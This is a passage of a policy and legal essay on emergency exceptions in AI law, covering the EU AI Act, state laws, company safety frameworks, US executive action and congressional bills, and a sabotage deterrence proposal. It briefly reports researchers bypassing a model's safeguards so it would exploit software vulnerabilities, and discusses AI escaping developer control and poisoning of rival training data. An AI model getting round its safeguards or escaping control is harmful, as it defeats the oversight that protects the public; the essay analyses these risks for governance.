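The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The company developing the model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. The company must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It does not need approval to train or release the model.

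Under Article 93, the Commission may later require a company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation gives rise to serious and substantiated concern about it. It may also have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a company that does not comply. These powers are discretionary, so the Commission can also leave a dangerous model on the market if it thinks the model is needed. If a company offers binding commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission may declare that it has no further grounds for action. Such a declaration is the closest the model rules come to officially permitting a risky model. None of these powers can retrieve weights that a company has already published.

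Article 2(3) is the more important provision for emergencies. It excludes AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company does the work. The exclusion would probably cover the secret training run described earlier if a member state asked a company to train the model only for its armed forces. If the state instead asked a company to publish the weights of a model that fixes software vulnerabilities, so that hospitals and power companies could use them, the purpose would no longer be exclusively military and the ordinary rules would apply. EU law is thus more lenient towards a secret military model than towards one shared for civilian defence, although both could be used against the same threat.

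It is also unclear whether the exclusion in Article 2(3) covers models. It exempts AI "systems", but the duties on systemic risk apply to "models", which the Act treats as a separate category, and the research exemptions in the same article mention both. A company that sold an army a model rather than a finished product might therefore have to argue that the exclusion applies. It probably does, because the Act also says that it does not affect member states' competence over national security, but a lawyer for the Commission could argue the opposite.

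In the *La Quadrature du Net* case of 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. That case concerned laws forcing private telecoms companies to keep data about their customers. The AI Act's wording on private companies seems designed to avoid a similar result, but no court has yet ruled on it.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act can exempt training, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, so a company that intends to sell the model has duties from then on. A company that trained a model without intending to sell it could claim the exemption without citing an emergency.

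Article 46 of the Act is much closer to a written rule for emergencies, but it applies to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in policing or critical infrastructure, and not to frontier models as such. It lets a national authority authorise a system that has not passed the usual checks, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In urgent cases, police or civil protection authorities may start using the system first and request authorisation without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules. Article 46 still shows that EU legislators can draft a power to authorise as well as a power to stop, though they did not write an equivalent for systemic-risk models.

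The code of practice that accompanies the Act is stricter than the Act in one respect. Companies that sign it promise not to develop a model further, release it or use it unless they find its systemic risks acceptable. The code makes no exception for a national emergency, so as written this is a prohibition. But companies choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, within the code's requirements, and signing is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

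The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is the first binding treaty on the technology, though it binds only states that ratify it. Under Article 3, matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided these activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Because the negotiators chose to exclude defence, the convention's silence on an emergency involving military AI is deliberate, in Siorat's terms.

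### California, New York and the companies' own rules

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind.

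SB 53 does not forbid a company to create a catastrophic risk. It also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal government contract. A company training a model for the Pentagon in an emergency could rely on both provisions. The exclusion covers only lawful activity, so somebody would still have to decide under federal law whether the government could request the training. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could decline to sue over an emergency, and a company that can afford a frontier training run could afford the penalty.

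New York came closer to a ban. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A survival claim would have mattered under that version, because a court would have had to decide whether a risk is "unreasonable" when the release might prevent a greater disaster. The standard was vague, but it would have given the court a rule to apply. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law follows California's transparency model and omits the prohibition, so a developer would not need a survival claim to defend a release under it.

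Other states may go further. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California published recommendations on 18 November for mandatory standards set by the state. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* groups these with two federal proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns, and objects that a law can create such a power in a sentence without specifying what evidence triggers it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to influence AI governance well beyond the state.

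SB 53 in effect leaves each large developer to write its own rule for extreme cases, because it requires the developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. If the framework says that the company will not train or release a certain kind of model, California can enforce that limit, subject to any exception in the framework.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, covered that case almost exactly. The company committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. It would do this only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. The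 policy did not require a government to agree, so the exception remained self-judging.

By October 2024 Anthropic had a broader exception, which no longer required an imminent catastrophe that AI could help prevent. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards on the ground that its contribution to the total risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

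In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It said it would still delay development if it believed it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. These conditions make the remaining commitment weakest when the company is behind, which is when a government afraid of a rival would be most likely to ask it for help. The argument is reasonable for one company, but every company that is not clearly ahead can make it.

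OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a similar clause with more conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. These are useful restraints, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. The clause covers a competitor's release but does not mention a state that keeps its system secret.

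Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less direct. It says that safeguards have much less value for society unless the whole industry adopts them, so it presents some of them as recommendations for all developers. Meta's 2025 framework includes the comparison with other models in its threshold, which depends on how far a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. If other models already provide the same help, a release may fall below the threshold and need no exception.

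A company can also rewrite its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The company could therefore remove a limit, begin the training run the next day and explain why weeks later. In the example where a rival state is only weeks from a dangerous system, the company might publish its explanation after the emergency had ended.

### China's distinction between development and service

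China's main rules on generative AI are interim measures in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service, so a training run for the government would normally fall outside them. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, which in practice gives officials considerable control over releases.

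The measures have no rule for a release that is both dangerous and urgently needed. For public services, they leave the decision to the discretion of officials, who could approve the release or ask for changes. The measures cover published weights less clearly, because they regulate the service people use rather than the file others can use to build a service.

China would not have to rely on AI rules in a war. Its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian goods, equipment and facilities after a decision to mobilise. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on a general mobilisation, so the law at least makes clear who determines that an emergency exists. But it was written with physical resources in mind, and it does not address whether a company should train or release an AI model that might itself cause a disaster.

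### Approval without a licence in the United States

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their most powerful models before a general release. The administration now has a large say, although Congress has not passed a licensing law. The formal basis for the new system is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June and which was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

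Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. Developers take part voluntarily, and under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order cites the President's general authority under the Constitution and federal law but doesn't name an AI statute.

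In practice, the arrangement has been less voluntary than the text suggests. In mid-June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards so that it would find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

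The export controls restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including users in the United States (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). By 27 June the department had lifted part of the ban and was controlling which companies could use the models (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model.

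In July CNBC reported that the government was dictating access to new models more generally (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But a White House official told the network that the government does not approve private companies' releases. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In August the administration invited companies to review its detailed framework (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026), but by mid-October it had still not published the document. Conner lists basic questions this leaves open, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with other governments.

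Conner's description seems more accurate than the official's. A company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's models will probably wait for government consent, whatever the order says about volunteering. But unlike a licence, the government's failure to object to a release gives the company no statutory approval to show a court later. Under section 5(c), the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States.

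Export control law gives officials firmer power, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sensitive technology and grant or refuse them. Giving a foreign national access can count as an export even inside the United States. The department can therefore authorise access to a dangerous model as well as stop it, and Congress exempted most of these decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies. But the power depends on foreign access, not on how dangerous the model is. An American company that trains a model at home with American staff does not normally export anything, and the export regulations generally do not cover published software. Officials have the most control when a company sells access through its own servers, which the company could switch off itself, and the least when it publishes the weights, which it cannot take back.

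The executive order also provides an alternative to publishing model weights. It instructs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A government that wanted to protect hospitals from an AI attack could give them supervised access to a defensive model without letting its rival download the weights. This would not help every organisation in time, but it would ease the pressure to choose between a complete ban and an irreversible release.

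The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The order also has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The federation proposes that independent, federally funded research centres assess the models and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for partners, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. This would make errors easier to catch but would not settle what those agencies should do if a model were both unsafe and urgently needed.

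The President may also be able to force a company to act. The Defense Production Act of 1950, whose main powers lapse unless Congress renews them, lets him require companies to put national defence contracts first. Section 707 protects a company from damages or penalties for obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Pentagon officials threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026. No court has decided whether the President could use it to compel a company to train a model that the company thinks unsafe, or to publish the weights. If he could, a company that obeyed could argue that section 707 makes it immune, an argument that no AI statute currently gives it.

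The administration's Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, uses pledges instead. In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the commitment as part of a self-regulatory approach. The task force and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December.

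Each company has pledged to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The "critical areas" that the controls must monitor are also not fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). None of the five commitments covers a company that wants to break its own standards in an emergency, or a government that asks it to.

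### The bills before Congress

Congress is considering much stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three similar bills, SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table below also covers two other proposals and the AI Kill Switch Act, and separates the power to stop a model from the power to authorise one.

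| Proposal | Stage | Power to stop | Power to authorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Refusing approval for a release | Ordinary licensing; no special emergency authorisation reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Blocking releases, emergency halting orders and limits on capability growth | None reported, though officials could decline to use their powers |
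| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Blocking dangerous models | None reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July | Orders to slow or shut down a system | None reported |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No published text in September | Blocking unsafe releases | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October | Blocking launches above a harm threshold | None reported |

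MONITOR is the only proposal that makes release depend on official approval. Senator Adam Schiff, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, presents it as a way to oversee the most advanced and dangerous development. Under a licensing law, a company in an emergency could ask a regulator for approval that would have legal force. But a licensing regulator can usually approve only what meets the statute's standard. If that standard required a model to be safe, the regulator might have no power to approve an unsafe one, however urgent the need. A company would also not need a release licence for a model it trained and kept for a government's private use.

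SAFE AI would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research this way.

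A government that thought a rival was weeks from a decisive system might claim that its survival depended on letting its own companies exceed a limit on capability growth. CAISI would set the limits under a discretionary power, so it could presumably loosen them too. Whether it could do so for one company, in secret or within days would depend on the procedures in the final text. If CAISI had to consult the public first, it could not respond to such an emergency in time, but the power to change a limit overnight would let it make exceptions almost without restriction.

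The emergency power would only allow officials to stop models, and Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as targeted authority over those that "pose a serious and immediate danger". The Commerce Secretary would receive this power almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, federal officials could halt a model in an emergency but would have few of the bill's ordinary standards to judge it by.

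The FRONTIER Act has changed several times. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the bill Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan began with, a 269-page draft released in June that covered everything from frontier models to the workforce. It would have overridden state AI laws. Their narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was sent to two House committees. It defined a frontier model by the same 10²⁶ operations as California's law, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

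The July version of the bill had stronger provisions for reporting danger than for responding to it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the bill shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and that three of its four triggers for a "critical safety incident" did not require any harm to have happened. But the government could act only on large events. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Under such a law, a company could train a dangerous model in an emergency without breaking a federal rule, unless officials intervened.

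The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) says developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Roll Call reports fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. The cybersecurity agency CISA would later write rules defining which companies, models and incidents the Act covers.

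Even a power that can only stop models can be dangerous to use, because a hospital network or power grid may come to depend on the model being stopped. SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be capable of a full shutdown and to take into account the risk that using it would disrupt critical infrastructure. The public descriptions of the federal emergency powers contain no similar requirement, and they leave open whether a company may delay a shutdown that it believes would kill people.

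Two less developed proposals raise the question of how certain officials must be before they intervene. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the extent of the government's power was still under discussion.

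Anthropic's leaked draft is more precise and would allow the government to block a model that risks killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, by developing a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) attributes these details to Politico. With a numerical threshold like this, officials know which harms count, but not whether to subtract the harms the model might prevent. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. That is plausible, because a specific statute might replace the broad and unsettled powers the administration has been using.

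None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. That helps if the main worry is weak federal standards, but it complicates an emergency exception. If Congress let the Commerce Secretary authorise a dangerous release that a state had banned, the authorisation might excuse the company only under federal law. The company would then have to argue in court that Congress had implicitly overridden the state's ban. To settle the extreme case clearly, Congress would therefore have to specify which other laws its rule overrides.

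An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, refers most openly to the government taking control of the technology itself. The text on Congress.wiki calls for proposed options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan within 360 days, but it would not give anyone the power to nationalise a company or approve an emergency training run.

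## How far is an AI emergency like nuclear self-defence?

Most AI laws either make no provision for a national emergency or exclude defence altogether. The 1996 opinion helps to justify this approach only if an AI emergency resembles the one the judges had in mind. By 1996 the nuclear powers had spent decades explaining when they might use their weapons. Claims that a country's survival depends on AI are newer and vaguer, and some lead to opposite conclusions.

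### AI as a matter of survival

American leaders usually talk about winning rather than surviving. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as the best humans at most mental work. It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who in August 2026 stressed the need to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Vice President JD Vance came closer to a survival claim in a May 2025 *New York Times* interview, where he worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

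AI companies have supplied the usual reason for treating a small lead as decisive. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that because AI can help to build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In January 2026 Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses" suddenly appearing in a data centre. He thought a competent security official would probably call it the most serious national security threat in a century.

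Researchers disagree about whether such a lead would threaten anyone's survival. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks). Other writers expect spies to copy any breakthrough before it becomes decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which looks at how the United States could reassure its rivals, reports Coates's conclusion that a country is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage from being the only one with powerful AI. Jackson, in a July 2026 paper for RAND, suggests that if AI incidents spread widely, a country's survival may depend on how well it can withstand and recover from them.

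Rendall and colleagues find that China, the supposed rival, does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Trump also insists that the United States is ahead and will stay there, which makes it hard for his government to claim that it must break safety rules to survive.

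Some researchers think the AI race itself threatens everyone's survival, and an official who claims that the nation must race to survive has to answer them. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might lose the race or start a war by racing, and that humans might lose control of the winning system. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it.

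### Comparing the two emergencies

A gap in the law is easier to defend when nobody could have written a sensible rule beforehand, or when there is no higher authority to apply one to the parties. It is harder to defend when the case will come up often, or when nobody can correct a wrong decision afterwards. The last column of the table applies these tests.

| Feature | Nuclear self-defence | AI emergency | Case for a gap in AI law |
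|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A state | A company, perhaps at a government's request | Weaker |
| The act | Using a weapon or threatening to | Training or releasing a model | Weaker, especially for training |
| Undoing it | Impossible after a detonation | Possible for most training runs, impossible for published weights | Stronger for training, weaker for publication |
| Knowledge of its effects | Good for blast and radiation, poor for escalation | Poor | Stronger |
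| Possible claimants | Nine nuclear-armed states | Many companies and governments | Weaker |
| Frequency | No use in war since 1945 | Perhaps with every generation of models | Weaker |
| Whose survival | The state's, and everyone's if the war escalates | The state's, its rivals' and perhaps everyone's | Weaker |

The first difference is consent, and it affects the closing rule. The permissive rule in *Lotus* rests on state consent, which is why Quane doubts that it extends to private actors. An AI statute binds a company that never agreed to it, so the company cannot argue that where the statute is silent, it keeps a freedom it never gave up. At most it has what Quane calls a factual permission, which gives it no right to act, and national law can still forbid what international law does not address.

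Quane also cites the Canadian Supreme Court, which in a case about Quebec's possible secession saw little use for the permissive rule where international law refers a question to national law. International law leaves most corporate conduct to national law. The International Court of Justice in 1996 was considering states, which have no legislature above them, whereas a parliament writing an AI statute has full authority over the companies it regulates and does not need their consent.

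An AI emergency is more like nuclear self-defence when a company acts at a government's request. Under the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, what a company does on a state's instructions counts as the state's own act. The state could then argue that its own survival was at stake, but the company would still have to answer to domestic courts.

The 1996 case was about using a weapon, whereas training a model is more like building one. Training takes weeks or months, while leaders under nuclear attack may have minutes. That leaves time for somebody to check a claim of emergency, so legislators have less excuse for not saying who should. If officials approve a training run by mistake, they can usually still have it stopped, so a gap in the law does less harm. Publishing the weights is more like detonating the weapon, because no later ruling can bring them back.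 A loss of control might also be final, even if the company had never released the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that "if we lose control, we cannot revert to a safer configuration".

The best reason to leave a gap in the law is uncertainty about what a training run will do. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations put the real risk below that. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a training run. Rendall and colleagues describe measurements of AI capability as imprecise and frequently wrong. The effect of a given capability on the balance of power is even harder to predict. A legislature that tried to list the runs that could save a country would probably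 list the wrong ones. But the same uncertainty undermines the claim that a country's survival depends on a run, because a government that cannot tell what the run will produce cannot show that the country needs it.

However, many more parties could claim an AI emergency than could claim nuclear self-defence. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but any country may fear a rival's AI, including countries with no leading developer of their own. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. Companies can also make claims, and some of their safety frameworks already let them relax safeguards when a competitor does. With each new generation of models, a company or government could say that a rival was about to pull ahead. Such claims might come up every year, so they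 need an ordinary procedure, whereas the Court could treat extreme self-defence as a remote possibility.

Judges Fleischhauer and Weeramantry had already disagreed about whether a state's survival should count for more than civilisation's. AI makes the conflict sharper, because a government that trained a system it could not control might lose the country it was trying to protect. A navy that drops a nuclear depth-charge does not face that risk from its own weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

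### Sabotage as self-preservation

A state can also cite its own survival as a reason to stop someone else's training run. This is the basis of the deterrence proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). The paper argues that a rival that builds superintelligence puts every other state's survival at risk, either by losing control of it or by keeping control and becoming a threat itself. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

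The authors describe a ladder of sabotage.

1. Spies find out what the rival is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training run, for example by corrupting its data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

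"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. States that know their rivals can wreck a bid for AI dominance should be deterred from making one. The paper argues that this standoff already exists, because data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and building them underground could take three to five times as long. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that states explain their escalation ladders to each other, build large data centres away from cities, leave them unfortified and accept inspections.

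One state's attempt to save itself would create an emergency for the other. If the law left open whether survival justifies breaking the rules, a government that ordered a forbidden training run could take this as permission to race, and its rival could take it as permission to attack. Each would then make the other's claim to be acting for survival more plausible, since a threat of sabotage is a reason to train quickly and in secret, and secrecy is a reason to attack early.

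Critics doubt that the threat would work. Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that another country's research is hard to monitor. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when the threat of mutual destruction kept the peace because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first. He and his RAND colleagues have warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

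Wildeford and Delaney were also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they questioned whether one state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. Delaney later split the argument into three steps and roughly estimated the odds of each. He gave about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gave a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. This is one researcher's judgement, and he notes that the steps affect each other, but a one-in-four chance of such a confrontation is high enough for lawmakers to plan for.

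Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivalry over superintelligence creates most of these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They answer the objection that no clear line separates acceptable from unacceptable development by arguing that deterrence often works without one. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit. They name one trigger, fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react.

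Vagueness can deter, as the nuclear powers believe. It works less well as a legal standard, because a government trying to avoid provoking an attack on its data centres needs to know what would make one lawful. Mazarr doubts that there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive unevenly across fields. If he is right, survival would never depend on a single training run, and an exception for extreme cases would have nothing definite to apply to.

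Sabotage might also become harder. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if developers learned to resist hackers and spies, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that states could instead get better at observing and disrupting each other's projects, and that a regime of mutual threats may arise by default.

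Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own infrastructure harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. By contrast, *Superintelligence Strategy* advises against fortifying data centres because it looks like preparation for a bid for dominance. Experts who disagree about whether such defences are reassuring or threatening are unlikely to agree soon on when a training run justifies force.

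### Could a training run be an armed attack?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can consider a bid for dominance through superintelligence "an act of war", and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. Lawyers who have looked at the question mostly disagree. Many governments read the UN Charter's right of self-defence as covering an imminent armed attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen say China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to meet that test, and conclude that the United States could not respond to it in self-defence. Their article, based on a 2024 book chapter, is about AI research in general. A training run about to produce a working superweapon would be a harder case, but the danger would still come from what the rival might do with the weapon later.

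The nearest precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Israel said that Iraq meant to build bombs there and use them against Israel, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by pre-emption. The comparison shows that powerful states act pre-emptively, but not that the law allows them to.

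They also predict that norms will adapt once governments grasp what superintelligence could do. Experience since 2001 suggests that this would take a long time. Kgomosotho (2025) recalls in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles* that some states responded to the September 11 attacks with terms such as "anticipatory self-defence" and "expanded imminence". More than two decades later, states remain deeply divided over them. Kgomosotho argues more broadly that new vocabulary does not change the law unless states consent. Delaney is more sympathetic to the logic of sabotage and regards cyberattacks as already normal, but he agrees that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms.

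Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, asks whether a state breaks the Charter when an AI system it has deployed does something nobody intended, such as a drone killing the wrong person across a border. This question arises only because the system has caused harm abroad. Whether an act counts as force under the Charter depends on its effects, and a training run inside a developer's own data centre has no such effects on another country. Releasing a model could eventually have them, but usually through the choices of whoever uses it.

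The saboteur is more likely to break the law. Destroying a data centre with missiles is plainly a use of force. According to Buchan, a growing number of states hold that a cyberattack can also be a use of force without causing physical damage, if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. He thinks disabling systems or deleting data can be enough. That could cover open attacks on a rival's AI project. Corn and Jensen think that secretly poisoning a rival's training data would probably not be a use of force, and that a carefully designed operation might not break any rule. But they add that such an operation could be unlawful intervention if it was meant to dictate another state's choices. Sabotage intended to make a rival abandon superintelligence seems to fit that description.

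The law therefore favours a state that trains a dangerous AI system over a rival that uses force to stop it. Training the system at home may break no international rule, but bombing the data centre may give the first state a right to defend itself.

Data centres are already targets in war. News emerged on 3 March 2026 that Iranian drones had hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026). Just Security asks whether such buildings are lawful military targets during a war. Iran was not trying to stop a training run, so the attacks are no precedent for MAIM, but they show that the fourth step of the ladder is physically possible against at least some data centres.

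### The plea of necessity

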